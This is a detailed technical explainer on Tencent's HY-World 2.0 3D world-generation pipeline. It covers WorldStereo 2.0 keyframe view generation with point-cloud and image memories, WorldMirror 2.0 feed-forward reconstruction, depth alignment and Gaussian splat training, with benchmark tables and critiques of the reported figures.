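WorldStereo 2.0 therefore generates only keyframes, a few widely spaced pictures that cover the whole movement. The VAE encodes each keyframe separately, as it already does with the first frame of a video, so Tencent could keep the existing VAE design. With 21 latent frames, for example, the model produces 21 pictures instead of 81, spaced about four times as far apart to cover the same path. GPUs can also encode and decode the keyframes in parallel. The keyframes are too sparse to watch as a video, but HY-World 2.0 only needs them to build the 3D scene.

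### Steering with points and rays

WorldStereo 2.0 receives the camera path in two forms. One is a point cloud made from the starting picture and drawn from each new camera pose, as in Voyager. This formula turns each pixel x into a point P in space:

P = R × D(x) × K⁻¹ × x̂

Here x̂ is the pixel's column and row, followed by a 1. K describes the lens, mainly its focal length, and multiplying by its inverse K⁻¹ turns the pixel's position into a direction. Multiplying by the depth D(x) gives a point relative to the camera, and the camera pose R moves that point to its place in the scene. *HY-World 2.0* assigns R and K to the new view, which is probably a slip, since the depth belongs to the starting picture.

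When the program draws the points from the new pose, near ones shift more than distant ones. The model uses the shifts as a guide to how far the camera has moved, and it has to fill the gaps that open up.

The other form describes the line of sight through every pixel with six numbers, as in GameCraft. This also works where there are no points, such as when the camera turns toward something outside the starting picture. But lines of sight alone don't determine the scale, so one unit of movement could be a step or a whole block. The points do determine it, because a nearby car would shift by a different amount in each case.

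### How much of the network to retrain

WorldStereo 1.0 could leave the main network unchanged because it used ordinary video latents. Keyframes are a different kind of input, so Tencent tested how much of the network to retrain for them. In the table, position error compares the camera's position with the requested one, and path error measures how far the path as a whole deviates. Lower is better for the errors and higher is better for the user study:

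| Encoding | Frozen parts of the main network | Rotation error | Position error | Path error | Users: camera | Users: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | All | 0.762 | 1.245 | 2.141 | 84.85% | 46.46% |
| Keyframes | All | 0.768 | 1.149 | 2.027 | – | – |
| Keyframes | None | 0.578 | 1.115 | 2.245 | 93.81% | 60.61% |
| Keyframes | Cross-attention | 0.684 | 1.243 | 2.111 | 93.13% | 60.95% |
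| Keyframes | Cross-attention and feed-forward | 0.492 | 0.968 | 1.768 | 92.44% | 64.39% |

With the whole network frozen, keyframes had little effect on camera movement and slightly lowered the image-quality scores. Retraining the whole network raised those scores, but the visual style drifted within a sequence, which Tencent attributes to overfitting. The best compromise was to freeze the cross-attention layers, which bring in the text prompt, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In a user study, this version was rated highest for quality, though slightly lower for camera movement than the fully retrained one. Tencent gave priority to the user study because automatic scores often don't match what people see.

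Tencent didn't retrain the main network with the old video encoding, so the table doesn't separate the effect of keyframes from the effect of more training. The restored frames are more direct evidence for keyframes, because they differ only in how the VAE encoded them.

### How closely it follows the path

Tencent compared the chosen version with other systems on 100 pictures from the WorldScore benchmark, using difficult camera paths. It tested both versions of WorldStereo without their memories. Q-Align measures image quality, and higher is better:

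| System | Rotation error | Position error | Path error | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 1.690 | 1.578 | 2.879 | 3.232 |
| Gen3C | 0.944 | 1.580 | 2.789 | 3.353 |
| WorldPlay | 3.481 | 1.288 | 2.722 | 3.628 |
| WorldPlay, trained with WorldCompass | 3.452 | 1.068 | 2.379 | 3.615 |
| WorldStereo 1.0 | 0.762 | 1.245 | 2.141 | 4.149 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 0.492 | 0.968 | 1.768 | 4.205 |

Compared with version 1.0, the rotation error fell by 35% and the position error by 22%, while image quality barely changed. WorldPlay scored slightly higher than WorldStereo 2.0 on CLIP-IQA+, one of the other quality measures (0.552 against 0.544). Its rotation error was much larger, but it was built to respond to a player rather than follow a path planned in advance.

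WorldStereo 1.0 had a rotation error of 0.132 in its own paper but 0.762 in the WorldStereo 2.0 tests, presumably because the new camera paths are harder. Scores from the two sets of tests therefore can't be compared directly.

### A shared point cloud for the layout

Camera control alone doesn't make the views from different paths consistent. If one path leads around the left of the car and another around the right, the model could generate two different versions of the car's back.

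Tencent's global-geometric memory gives every path the same point cloud. It adds points from other views, P_other, to those from the starting picture, P_start:

P_global = [P_start, P_other]

When HY-World 2.0 generates a scene, this is the panorama's point cloud, which covers the car, the wall and the houses on all sides.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to treat the points as a rough guide to the camera's movement. This protects the model from bad depth estimates but also leads it to ignore most of the shapes in the cloud, even when they are correct, so supplying more points isn't enough. Tencent therefore trained it further on scenes with points from additional views to teach it to follow the shapes. For version 1.0, Zhang and colleagues also removed a large share of the added points at random, sometimes in a single rectangular block, so that the model wouldn't rely on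 a complete cloud.

In WorldStereo 1.0, a reconstruction model turned the new frames into points after each clip and added them to the point cloud. WorldStereo 2.0 uses the panorama's cloud throughout, and the released code draws it along all the paths before the model generates any pictures. This avoids a reconstruction after every path and keeps mistakes in the new pictures out of the shared cloud. But the cloud never includes the back of the car, which the panorama couldn't show, so consistency there depends on the second memory.

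### Earlier pictures for the detail

A point cloud can capture the car's door but is too coarse to preserve its scratches or lettering. WorldStereo 2.0 gets such details from a spatial-stereo memory, a collection of pictures with their camera poses. The collection starts with ordinary views cut from the panorama and grows as the model generates keyframes. For a new camera path, the program retrieves the stored pictures that overlap most with the new views. It measures overlap by the volume of space that both cameras can see.

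Zhang and colleagues tested on ten panoramas whether the growing collection helps. With only the panorama's views, the overlap scores for four camera movements totaled 167.2. When the program also stored the generated pictures, the total rose to 177.1, and 45% of the retrieved pictures came from earlier clips. The gain is modest, but overlap doesn't measure all the information a stored picture adds. For example, a picture from behind the car shows things that appear nowhere in the panorama.

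#### Two pictures side by side

WorldStereo 2.0 places each retrieved picture beside the view it is generating, like two halves of one wide picture. The network identifies every patch by time, row and column. If a picture is 96 latent columns wide, the new view takes columns 1 to 96 and the retrieved picture takes columns 97 to 192, with the same time for both. The network can then match a scratch on a door in the retrieved picture to its place in the new view. The method is named after stereo matching, which also looks for the same point in two pictures.

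When Tencent instead added the retrieved pictures as extra frames in the sequence, PSNR fell from 21.06 to 19.83 dB and the rotation error rose from 0.329 to 0.545. The pictures come from different paths and may jump from one side of the street to the other, while a video network is designed for sequences in which neighboring frames are similar.

WorldStereo 1.0 also placed the pictures side by side, but it processed them in a separate network. Each new view could draw only on its own retrieved picture, and a color-coded map, which Zhang and colleagues called critical, gave the 3D position of every pixel in both. Version 2.0 replaces the map with just the camera poses, seven numbers for each picture, so the main network has to find the matching patches itself. But every new view can now draw on all the retrieved pictures. The program also retrieves fewer pictures than there are new views,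 which reduces computation.

To learn this, the model needs examples of two camera paths through the same place, which are rare in real footage. Tencent took pairs of sections from the same recording that overlap in time by 30% to 90%. Some of the retrieved frames lie outside the section the model has to generate, so the model can't simply fill in the frames between them. Tencent also rendered scenes in Unreal Engine with several camera paths through each.

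### Training on flawed memories

In use, both memories contain mistakes. The point cloud comes from estimated depth, and more and more of the stored pictures are the model's own work. A model trained only on clean data would trust them too much, so Tencent deliberately degraded the training data:

- It reduced the resolution of half the depth maps by averaging neighboring values, which mixes near and far distances at the edges of objects.
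- It blurred 10% of the depth maps slightly to produce stray floating points.
- It left the original errors in the estimated depth for half the samples from real footage.
- It added motion blur and color changes to some retrieved pictures, and cropped pictures at random to vary how much they overlap.

Distorting the point cloud more strongly made the model rely too little on the points, and the geometry no longer matched from one path to the next.

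### What the memories add

Tencent measured these choices by comparing generated views with real ones. Each row in the table includes the changes in the rows above it. Higher is better for PSNR, and lower is better for the errors:

| Change | PSNR (dB) | Rotation error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera control only | 16.13 | 0.396 | 0.053 |
| Both memories | 20.94 | 0.407 | 0.047 |
| Feed-forward layers also trained | 21.56 | 0.351 | 0.036 |
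| Degraded point clouds | 21.36 | 0.360 | 0.050 |
| Degraded retrieved pictures | 20.86 | 0.322 | 0.049 |
| Camera poses for the pictures | 21.06 | 0.329 | 0.042 |
| Twice as many examples per training step | 21.63 | 0.296 | 0.036 |
| Distillation to four steps | 21.84 | 0.316 | 0.052 |

The memories made by far the largest difference, reducing the typical pixel error from about 16% to 9%. Tencent added them at the same time, so the table doesn't show what each contributed. Zhang and colleagues added them one at a time to version 1.0, in a test on 100 scenes. The point cloud raised PSNR from 14.64 to 17.45 dB and almost halved the rotation error. Adding the retrieved pictures raised PSNR to 18.40 dB but slightly increased the rotation error. In that test, the retrieved pictures were real frames, which are better references than the generated pictures the model often has to use in practice.

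Training the feed-forward layers helped here, although freezing them had worked best in the first stage.

Degrading the data lowered the score by about 0.7 dB in total. A drop is expected in a test with clean inputs, where the model gains nothing from being prepared for errors. *HY-World 2.0* calls the degradation crucial for robustness but gives no scores for flawed inputs, which are needed to test that claim.

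### From 40 steps to four

Before distillation, WorldStereo 1.0 needed 40 denoising steps per clip, and each step took two passes through the network, one with the prompt and one without. The distilled model needs four steps with one pass each, which reduces the total from 80 passes to 4. On eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, the time per clip fell from 173 seconds to 9.

Both versions of WorldStereo use distribution matching distillation, in which the student only has to match the slow model statistically, as in WorldPlay. The gradient that training uses to adjust the student's parameters θ is

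∇L = −average of [(s_real(xₜ, t) − s_fake(xₜ, t)) × dxₜ/dθ]

The student generates a picture, and the program adds noise at level t to get xₜ. The average covers different noise levels and different starting noise. Each s is a score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy picture more probable. The slow model supplies s_real, and a third model, which trains on the student's pictures, supplies s_fake. The factor dxₜ/dθ is how xₜ changes with the student's parameters.

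For example, a number in the latent picture might average 5 in the slow model's pictures and 3 in the student's, and follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in both. Each score is then that model's average minus the current value. If the student produces a 4, s_real is 5 − 4 = 1 and s_fake is 3 − 4 = −1. The difference is 2, so training pushes the number up. Once the two averages match, the difference is zero and the push stops. Without s_fake, training would pull every picture toward the most probable one, and the student would lose variety.

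The third model has to keep up with the student, so it is updated five times for every student update. Zhang and colleagues also found that the student tended to copy the slow model's flaws, such as oversaturated colors, especially on difficult paths. They avoided this by training on easier paths and better pictures.

For version 1.0, Tencent distilled only the camera-controlled generator and attached the memories afterward, because it had too little memory data with accurate depth. Version 2.0 no longer needs the 3D position maps, and Tencent had more rendered scenes, so it could distill the model with the memories included. PSNR even rose slightly, from 21.63 to 21.84 dB. Tencent describes the camera control as comparable, but the position error rose from 0.036 to 0.052 and the path error from 0.041 to 0.072.

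Even with the distilled model, generating the views is the slowest stage of HY-World 2.0. It takes 286 of the 712 seconds needed for a scene.

### Rebuilding a real place from one picture

Tencent also ran a more demanding test of whether the generated views fit together in 3D. It gave each system one picture of a real place from Tanks and Temples or MipNeRF360, two standard datasets. It then turned each system's views into a point cloud and compared it with one reconstructed from many real photos.

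Precision is the percentage of generated points that lie close enough to a real one. Recall is the percentage of real points that have a generated point close enough to them. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table adds a column with the F1 score calculated from the published precision and recall:

| System | Tanks and Temples: precision | Recall | F1, published | F1, calculated | MipNeRF360: F1, published |
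|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 33.59 | 35.34 | 36.73 | 34.4 | 28.75 |
| Gen3C | 46.73 | 25.51 | 31.24 | 33.0 | 35.26 |
| Lyra | 50.38 | 28.67 | 32.54 | 36.5 | 36.05 |
| FlashWorld | 26.58 | 20.72 | 22.29 | 23.3 | 42.60 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 43.62 | 41.02 | 41.43 | 42.3 | 51.27 |
| WorldStereo 2.0, distilled | 40.41 | 44.41 | 43.16 | 42.3 | 50.52 |

WorldStereo 2.0 has the best F1 scores on both collections. On Tanks and Temples, Lyra and Gen3C are more precise but miss much more of the scene.

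On Tanks and Temples, the published F1 scores for SEVA and the distilled WorldStereo 2.0 are too high for their published precision and recall. Four other scores are too low, which could be because Tencent calculated F1 for each scene and then averaged the results. That average can be lower than the F1 of the average precision and recall, but never higher. For example, if one scene has a precision of 60 and a recall of 20, and another has the reverse, both have an F1 of 30, but their average precision and recall are both 40, which would give an F1 of 40. Averaging therefore can't explain the two high scores, so each of those rows must contain an error or use a different calculation. The model card repeats the same figures.

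WorldStereo 2.0 still leads despite this, because even SEVA's published score is well below the undistilled model's. But it is no longer certain that distillation improved the result on Tanks and Temples. On MipNeRF360, where none of the scores is too high, distillation lowered F1 slightly.

The table also leaves out WorldStereo 1.0, so it doesn't show how much the new version improved reconstruction. The scores in the earlier paper can't be compared directly with the new ones because Tencent has changed the camera paths. Gen3C was well ahead of SEVA on Tanks and Temples in the old test but is behind it in the new one.

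Zhang and colleagues focused the original test on foreground objects. A model can often infer their hidden sides from symmetry, but a plausible guess can still count as an error.

### What rivals found

Other groups have mostly tested HY-World 2.0 as a whole, so their results don't show how well WorldStereo 2.0 works on its own. *World-delta* (2026) reports that its own single-picture scene generator outperformed HY-World 2.0 on most measures. The tests used two datasets, Tanks and Temples and RealEstate10K (videos of homes). The other systems in the comparison often left large holes in areas the picture didn't show.

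Mismatches remain between HY-World 2.0's views despite the two memories. *Valerant* attributes them mainly to generating the scene in sequence. Once the model has generated a view of a car from the left, for example, the views along later camera paths have to match it, even if it fits badly with what they show.

The same order limits other uses of the memory. *ConsistWorld* (2026), a paper on worlds with several agents, used the four-step WorldStereo with memory to generate two cameras' views of the same place. It had to generate the first camera's views before the second's, so the second could draw on the first but not the other way around.

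## WorldMirror 2.0: geometry from photos and video

WorldMirror 2.0 turns flat pictures into 3D geometry. The pictures can come from WorldStereo 2.0 or from video of a real place, such as a kitchen.

Older reconstruction software finds matching points in several photos, then repeatedly adjusts its estimates of the points and cameras until they fit together. WorldMirror uses feed-forward reconstruction instead. A network trained on scenes with known geometry predicts everything in one pass, which takes about two seconds for 32 small pictures on a data-center GPU.

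### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the design dates from version 1.0, released in October 2025. Liu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *WorldMirror*, started from VGGT, a reconstruction model that accepts only photos, and added optional inputs for what the user already knows. The network cuts each photo into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a token. The user can add three kinds of data:

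- The camera pose, seven numbers per photo, becomes one extra token.
- The focal length and image center, four numbers in all, become another token.
- A depth map covers the whole picture, so the network cuts it into patches too and adds each depth token to the image token for the same patch.

Appending the depth tokens to the sequence instead would double its length, and attention would need about four times as many comparisons.

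Liu and colleagues also tried representing the camera pose by the line of sight through every pixel, as GameCraft and WorldStereo do. Representing it with a single token worked slightly better, averaging 61.1 against 60.4 over several accuracy measures, and needed far fewer parameters.

During training, the program left out each kind of extra data half the time, so about one example in eight had only photos. This lets the finished model work with any combination of the extra data, including none.

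The transformer alternates between attention within each photo and attention across all of them. Separate decoders then produce a depth map, surface normals, a 3D point for every pixel, the camera poses and focal lengths, and Gaussian splats.

The program starts with one splat per pixel, or 6.3 million for 32 pictures of 518 by 378 pixels, and merges those that fall into the same small cube. Liu and colleagues trained the geometry first, then froze it and trained only the splat decoder. They compared the splats with photos from new positions as well as with the input photos, because splats can reproduce the inputs and still look wrong from elsewhere. Without the new positions, PSNR fell from 20.29 to 18.51 dB in a test with two input photos.

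### How much the extra data helps

On 7-Scenes, a collection of indoor recordings, the points that version 1.0 predicted from photos alone were on average 4.3 centimeters from the real surface. Adding only the focal length made almost no difference. Adding only depth maps reduced the average distance to 3.8 centimeters, adding only camera poses reduced it to 2.3, and adding all three reduced it to 1.8.

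These tests used correct data. Liu and colleagues also added errors on purpose and found that the model tolerates wrong camera directions well. With poses rotated by 40 degrees, the error on 7-Scenes rose only from 2.2 to 2.5 centimeters, still far better than with no poses. A wrong focal length did more damage. On DTU, a collection of small objects, the error was 0.98 millimeters without any extra data and 2.69 millimeters with the focal length set to 60% of its true value. A user who has to guess the focal length is therefore better off leaving it out.

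### Positions that work at any resolution

Version 1.0 had trouble with pictures larger than those it was trained on, because it numbered the patches 0, 1, 2 and so on. The attention step uses these numbers to represent how far apart two patches are. If the network was trained on rows of 8 patches and then receives a row of 16, positions 8 to 15 never appeared in its training.

In version 2.0, every row runs from −1 to 1, however many patches it contains. For patch i in a row of n patches, the position is

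position = (2i + 1) / n − 1

In a row of 8, the first patch is at 1/8 − 1 = −0.875, the next at −0.625 and the last at 0.875. In a row of 16, the positions run from −0.9375 to 0.9375 in steps of 0.125. Counting from 0, patch 3 of the short row is at −0.125, and patches 6 and 7 of the long row cover the same part of the picture, at −0.1875 and −0.0625. All the new positions fall between familiar ones except the two outermost, which lie slightly outside the old range. The same formula applies to the columns.

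Tencent tested both versions at three resolutions: low (about 182 by 252 pixels), medium (378 by 518) and high (756 by 1,036). In the table, the camera score is the percentage of photo pairs for which the model got the relative camera position right, averaged over tolerances up to 30 degrees. Point error is the average distance from a predicted point to the real surface on 7-Scenes, and normal error comes from ScanNet, another indoor collection. PSNR compares pictures drawn from the splats with real photos:

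| Measure | 1.0, low | 1.0, medium | 1.0, high | 2.0, low | 2.0, medium | 2.0, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera score (higher is better) | 80.55 | 86.13 | 66.29 | 83.43 | 86.48 | 86.89 |
| Point error, cm | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal error, degrees | 14.4 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| PSNR, dB (higher is better) | 20.38 | 21.34 | 17.78 | 20.14 | 20.07 | 19.98 |

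At high resolution, version 1.0 gets much worse on every measure, while 2.0 stays close to its medium-resolution results. Its point error still rises from 3.3 to 3.7 centimeters on 7-Scenes and from 3.9 to 4.6 on NRGBD, a third collection of indoor scenes. It falls only on the small objects of DTU, from 1.01 to 0.85 millimeters. *HY-World 2.0* therefore overstates the result when it says that performance holds or improves on every benchmark.

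The new numbering may not explain all of the improvement, either. Tencent trained version 1.0 on pictures of 100,000 to 250,000 pixels and version 2.0 on pictures of 50,000 to 500,000. The high-resolution pictures have about 783,000 pixels, three times the old maximum but only 1.6 times the new one. Training the old design on the wider range would have separated the two effects.

Users can also easily exceed the training range. According to Tencent's manual, *HunyuanWorld 2.0*, the software by default scales the longest side to at most 952 pixels. A large photo in the common 4:3 shape then measures 952 by 714, or about 680,000 pixels.

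### Tying depth to surface normals

Version 1.0 learned depth and surface normals separately, so nothing forced the two to agree. In version 2.0, the training program also calculates normals from the predicted depth map, using the cross product of neighboring points, and penalizes the angle between these and the correct normals:

loss = average of arccos(normal from depth · correct normal)

The dot is the dot product, which for two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them.

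This heavily penalizes small bumps. Suppose a kitchen wall directly faces the camera, 2 meters away, and the focal length is 400 pixels. Neighboring pixels then show points 5 millimeters apart. If the model places one point 1 millimeter too close, the distance is wrong by only 0.05%, but the surface between that point and its neighbor tilts by arctan(1/5), or about 11 degrees. But shifting the entire wall by 10 centimeters wouldn't change its normals, so the network still needs measured distances from another source.

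Measured depth in real recordings often has gaps or noise. Replacing it with pseudo-labels, which are predictions from another model, can introduce inconsistencies. A depth model that looks at one photo at a time may put a kitchen wall at 3 meters in one photo and 3.2 in the next, and training on both produces point clouds in which the wall appears as two layers. Normals avoid this problem because the wall faces the same way whatever its distance. Tencent therefore used a separate model to predict normals for real photos and calculated them from the exact depth for computer-generated scenes.

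The normals improved on all three test datasets. At medium resolution, the average error fell from 13.8 to 12.3 degrees on ScanNet, from 15.1 to 13.9 on NYUv2 and from 16.6 to 14.2 on iBims-1. Version 2.0 also beat models built only for this task, the best of which had an average error of 16.0 degrees on ScanNet. Tencent also added Unreal Engine scenes to the training data and didn't test the changes separately, so it's unknown how much the new loss contributed.

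### Marking pixels without a usable distance

Sky pixels have no usable distance, and sensors often fail on a window or at the edge of a table. Version 1.0 learned how confident to be about each pixel, but users had to choose their own cutoff for discarding points. Version 2.0 also predicts the probability p that a pixel's depth is valid. Its loss for each pixel is

loss = −[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]

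where m is 1 for a valid pixel and 0 for an invalid one. For a sky pixel, a prediction of p = 0.1 costs 0.11 and p = 0.9 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The rendering software supplies the correct answers for computer-generated scenes, while Tencent marked the sky, extreme distances and large jumps in depth as invalid in real photos. By default, the released software combines the model's prediction of invalid areas with a separate sky detector and removes points at the edges of objects.

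### A budget of tokens

The number of tokens largely determines how much GPU memory a training example needs. Version 1.0 chose the resolution and the number of pictures independently, so Tencent had to leave enough memory for the maximum number of pictures at the highest resolution, although most examples used much less.

In version 2.0, the program chooses the resolution first and then calculates how many pictures fit into a fixed budget, for example 25,000 tokens per GPU. A picture of 518 by 378 pixels contains 37 × 27 = 999 patches, each counted as one token, so 25 pictures fit. At 500,000 pixels, the limit is 9 pictures. At 50,000 pixels, 98 would fit, but Tencent caps the number at 48. The program then picks a random number of pictures up to the limit. If it picks 8 when 25 would fit, it can add two more scenes of 8 pictures each to fill the GPU.

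Training has three stages. The first uses only the datasets' own labels. In the second, Tencent adds the loss that ties depth to normals and uses a much larger share of computer-generated scenes. In the third, it freezes the geometry and trains the splat decoder, which starts from a copy of the depth decoder's weights. Both versions have about 1.2 billion parameters, according to the *HY-World 2.0* model card, so the improvements don't come from a larger network.

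### How it compares with its rivals

The strongest rival in Tencent's tests is π³, an open model from 2025. The table compares the models at medium resolution with only photos as input. Depth error is the average error as a percentage of the true distance, and the last row gives the percentage of pixels for which the predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25:

| Measure | VGGT | π³ | WorldMirror 1.0 | WorldMirror 2.0 |
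|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point error, 7-Scenes (cm) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Point error, NRGBD (cm) | 5.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Point error, DTU (mm) | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Camera score (higher is better) | 77.62 | 85.90 | 86.13 | 86.48 |
| Depth error (%) | 25.6 | 15.1 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Depth within a factor of 1.25 (%, higher is better) | 78.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 80.6 |

Version 2.0 leads clearly on 7-Scenes and narrowly on DTU and the camera score. On NRGBD, its error is 50% larger than that of π³. π³ also has a lower depth error (15.1%) than version 2.0, even when version 2.0 runs at high resolution (16.2%). *HY-World 2.0* nevertheless says that version 1.0 had already surpassed all the other models on point reconstruction.

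Point error also covers only the points a model predicts. To find missing parts, Tencent measured the average distance from the real surface to the nearest predicted point. On DTU, this distance worsened from 1.78 millimeters in version 1.0 to 1.89 in version 2.0, compared with 1.85 for π³.

Version 2.0 reduces its point error on NRGBD to 1.3 centimeters when it also receives camera poses, focal lengths and depth maps. π³ received only photos, so comparing it with this result isn't fair, but the result matters for generated scenes, where HY-World 2.0 already has the camera poses.

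Most of these tests used indoor scenes or small objects. Version 1.0 was weaker on street scenes. Its depth error on KITTI, a collection of driving videos, was 6.3%, compared with 3.8% for π³. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of street scenes in the training data. Tencent didn't repeat this test for version 2.0, but it acknowledges that the new model still struggles with very difficult outdoor scenes, even when given the camera poses.

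Robot cameras may also be a problem. *SpatialBench* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 versions of reconstruction models, including WorldMirror 1.0, on 19 datasets. It found that the main weakness of current models was handling views from head-mounted and robot-wrist cameras, and that adding more of the usual training data alone wouldn't fix this.

### Speed and memory

Tencent measured how the model copes with more pictures of 518 by 378 pixels on Nvidia H20 GPUs. Each cell gives the memory per GPU and the time for one pass:

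| Setup | 32 pictures | 64 pictures | 128 pictures | 256 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 32-bit numbers | 25 GB, 2.5 s | 39 GB, 6.3 s | 59 GB, 18.0 s | Out of memory |
| 1 GPU, mostly 16-bit numbers | 15 GB, 2.1 s | 25 GB, 5.7 s | 42 GB, 17.0 s | 75 GB, 57.0 s |
| 4 GPUs, all optimizations | 14 GB, 0.9 s | 25 GB, 2.2 s | 43 GB, 5.6 s | 79 GB, 17.5 s |

Doubling the number of pictures more than doubles the processing time, because the number of token pairs quadruples. On one GPU at 16-bit precision, 256 pictures take 3.4 times as long as 128.

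When the model runs on four GPUs, they split the transformer's tokens among them, and each GPU then decodes its share of the pictures. This makes the model about three times faster but saves hardly any memory per GPU. The memory savings come almost entirely from storing numbers at lower precision. Tencent also divides the model's weights among the GPUs, but 1.2 billion parameters at two bytes each take up only 2.4 gigabytes, so storing a quarter of them on each GPU saves at most 1.8 gigabytes per GPU.

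For a casual video, a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory might barely be enough at this picture size, because the software extracts at most 32 frames by default.

### Splats in one pass

The splats are the only output that got worse at medium resolution, the usual setting. Their PSNR fell from 21.34 dB in version 1.0 to 20.07 dB in version 2.0, meaning the typical pixel error rose from 8.6% to 9.9%. At high resolution, version 2.0 is ahead by 2.2 dB, but version 1.0 at medium resolution still has the highest PSNR of all. Tencent describes the new scores as stable and doesn't explain the drop. It aimed most of its changes at geometry, which may be why the pictures didn't benefit.

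*InfiniSplat v2* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new splat generator with ten rivals, including WorldMirror 2.0. The researchers tested on six datasets with 4, 8 or 16 input pictures, and their model had the best average on two measures of how similar pictures look to human viewers. They found blur, ghosting and missing detail in the other systems' results.

The two groups disagree about where the splats should go. Hu and colleagues put each splat exactly where a frozen geometry network places the point, so training can't compensate for a bad color by moving the splat. WorldMirror's splat decoder predicts separate positions. Liu and colleagues tested both options with version 1.0, and separate positions raised PSNR from 25.08 to 25.75 dB on one dataset but made almost no difference on another. Hu and colleagues also changed the training views and the network, so their better results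 don't show which option is better.

Briefly fitting the splats to the photos improves them considerably. With 32 photos of homes, version 1.0 reached 25.14 dB in under two seconds. Fitting its splats for 1,000 steps raised this to 27.79 dB and took 23 seconds. Starting from random points, 3,000 steps took 19 seconds and reached 26.03 dB. On another dataset, however, the random start did better, reaching 26.45 dB compared with 25.98 dB.

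More photos also help fitting more than they help a single pass. In a test on a computer-generated city, doubling the photos from 100 to 200 raised standard Gaussian splatting from 18.21 to 19.54 dB, while version 1.0 fell from 20.88 to 20.36 dB. Version 1.0 still scored higher, although it had never trained on more than 24 images at a time.

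## Building the finished world and comparing it with Marble

By the end of the third stage, HY-World 2.0 has a panorama, a point cloud made from it and hundreds of generated pictures of the street. The fourth stage, which Tencent calls world composition, combines them into one scene. The program adds points for surfaces hidden from the panorama, such as the back of the parked car, and then fits 3D Gaussian splats to the pictures. Finally, it extracts a mesh for collisions.

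### Fitting each depth map to the panorama

WorldMirror 2.0 estimates depth and surface normals for a sample of the generated pictures and for views cut from the panorama. It is also given the camera poses that WorldNav planned, which are slightly wrong if WorldStereo 2.0's pictures deviate from the planned path. In Tencent's examples, its point clouds are still more coherent than those of MapAnything and DepthAnything 3, two other reconstruction models given the same poses.

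The depth maps don't yet have the same scale as the panorama's point cloud. To correct this, the program draws the panorama's points from each picture's camera pose, which gives a reference distance for some of the pixels. It then looks for a scale γ and a shift β that bring WorldMirror's depth into line with the reference. According to a footnote in *HY-World 2.0*, it does this with disparity, which is 1 divided by the depth:

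1 / aligned depth = γ / WorldMirror depth + β

Suppose a picture shows the car from behind and to one side. The panorama's points put the side of the car 4 meters from the new camera and the house wall 10 meters away, while WorldMirror estimates 2 and 4 meters. A scale alone can't fix this, because the car needs a factor of 2 and the wall a factor of 2.5. With γ = 0.6 and β = −0.05, both fit:

- Car: 0.6 / 2 − 0.05 = 0.25, which is 4 meters.
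- Wall: 0.6 / 4 − 0.05 = 0.10, which is 10 meters.

The program can now also place the trunk, which the panorama does not show. WorldMirror estimates its depth at 2.4 meters, so its aligned disparity is 0.6 / 2.4 − 0.05 = 0.20, which corresponds to a depth of 5 meters.

Tencent chose disparity because it aligns the foreground better. A 10-centimeter error changes the disparity by about 0.024 at 2 meters but by only 0.00025 at 20 meters, so nearby objects influence the fit much more.

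Some of the reference distances are wrong. The panorama's cloud has no points on the back of the car, for example, so in a view from behind, points on the front can show through and give a distance that is too large. The program leaves out pixels where the two sources' depths differ most, or where their surface normals differ by more than 90 degrees. It also leaves out the sky, the edges of objects and pixels with low confidence. It then applies RANSAC to the remaining pixels. This standard method calculates a fit from a few randomly chosen pixels, counts how many others match it, and repeats this to find the fit with the most matches.

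#### Replacing bad fits

A fit can still fail, for instance when a picture shows almost nothing that was visible in the panorama. To find such failures, the program compares the fits. It applies each picture's γ and β to nine test depths spread evenly over the scene's range. If the median result for one test depth is 10 meters and one picture gives 14, that picture is off by 40%.

The program judges each picture by its largest deviation over the nine depths and counts the worst 10% as outliers. It gives each outlier the γ and β of the nearest good picture on the same path. If every picture on a path is an outlier, it discards all of that path's depth maps.

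Because the cutoff is a percentage, the program replaces about 20 fits out of 200 even when all of them are good. This probably does little harm, since neighboring pictures should have similar fits. It would be worse if 30 fits were bad, because about 10 would remain, and each could add a second copy of the house wall next to the first.

The program then turns the aligned depth maps into points, adds them to the panorama's point cloud, and thins the result by merging the points within each small cube of space.

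Tencent compared this procedure with video2world, another reconstruction method, using 300 pictures from WorldStereo 2.0 per scene. Video2world aligns point clouds by repeatedly matching nearby points and moving the clouds closer together, which took about five hours per scene. Tencent's alignment took less than two minutes, mainly because it relies on known camera poses. Tencent calls the quality comparable, but supports this only with pictures.

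HY-World 2.0 generates all its pictures before this stage, so if the combined point cloud has a gap, no later step generates another view of it. *Valerant* describes a system that reconstructs as it goes. At every step, a video world model generates five possible movements, and the software reconstructs each one in 3D and keeps the one that adds the most to the map without a collision. This lets the system react to gaps, but its finished map is a point cloud rather than a set of splats.

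### Training the splats

The program turns the combined point cloud into splats and adjusts them until renderings of the scene match the pictures. Standard splat training, designed for real photos, caused two problems here.

The point cloud has far too many points in plain areas such as the road and the sky, which slows the display. Thinning it evenly solves this but also removes points from detailed areas, such as the lettering on a shop sign. Standard training can restore the detail by copying and splitting splats, but in generated scenes this also produced "floaters," stray blobs hanging in the air.

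Most of the floaters came from the sky. The depth maps give no distance for it, so a pale blue splat 10 meters above the street can match the training pictures as well as one far behind the houses. From a new position, the nearby splat shows up as a blue smudge in front of a roof. Tencent therefore keeps the sky's points separate and lets only the other points produce new splats.

#### Removing redundant splats

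To reduce the number of splats, Tencent uses an existing method called MaskGaussian. It gives each splat a probability of being present. Whenever the program draws a training view, it uses these probabilities to set a mask M for each splat at random, either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The color of a pixel is then

C = M₁c₁α₁ + M₂c₂α₂(1 − M₁α₁) + …

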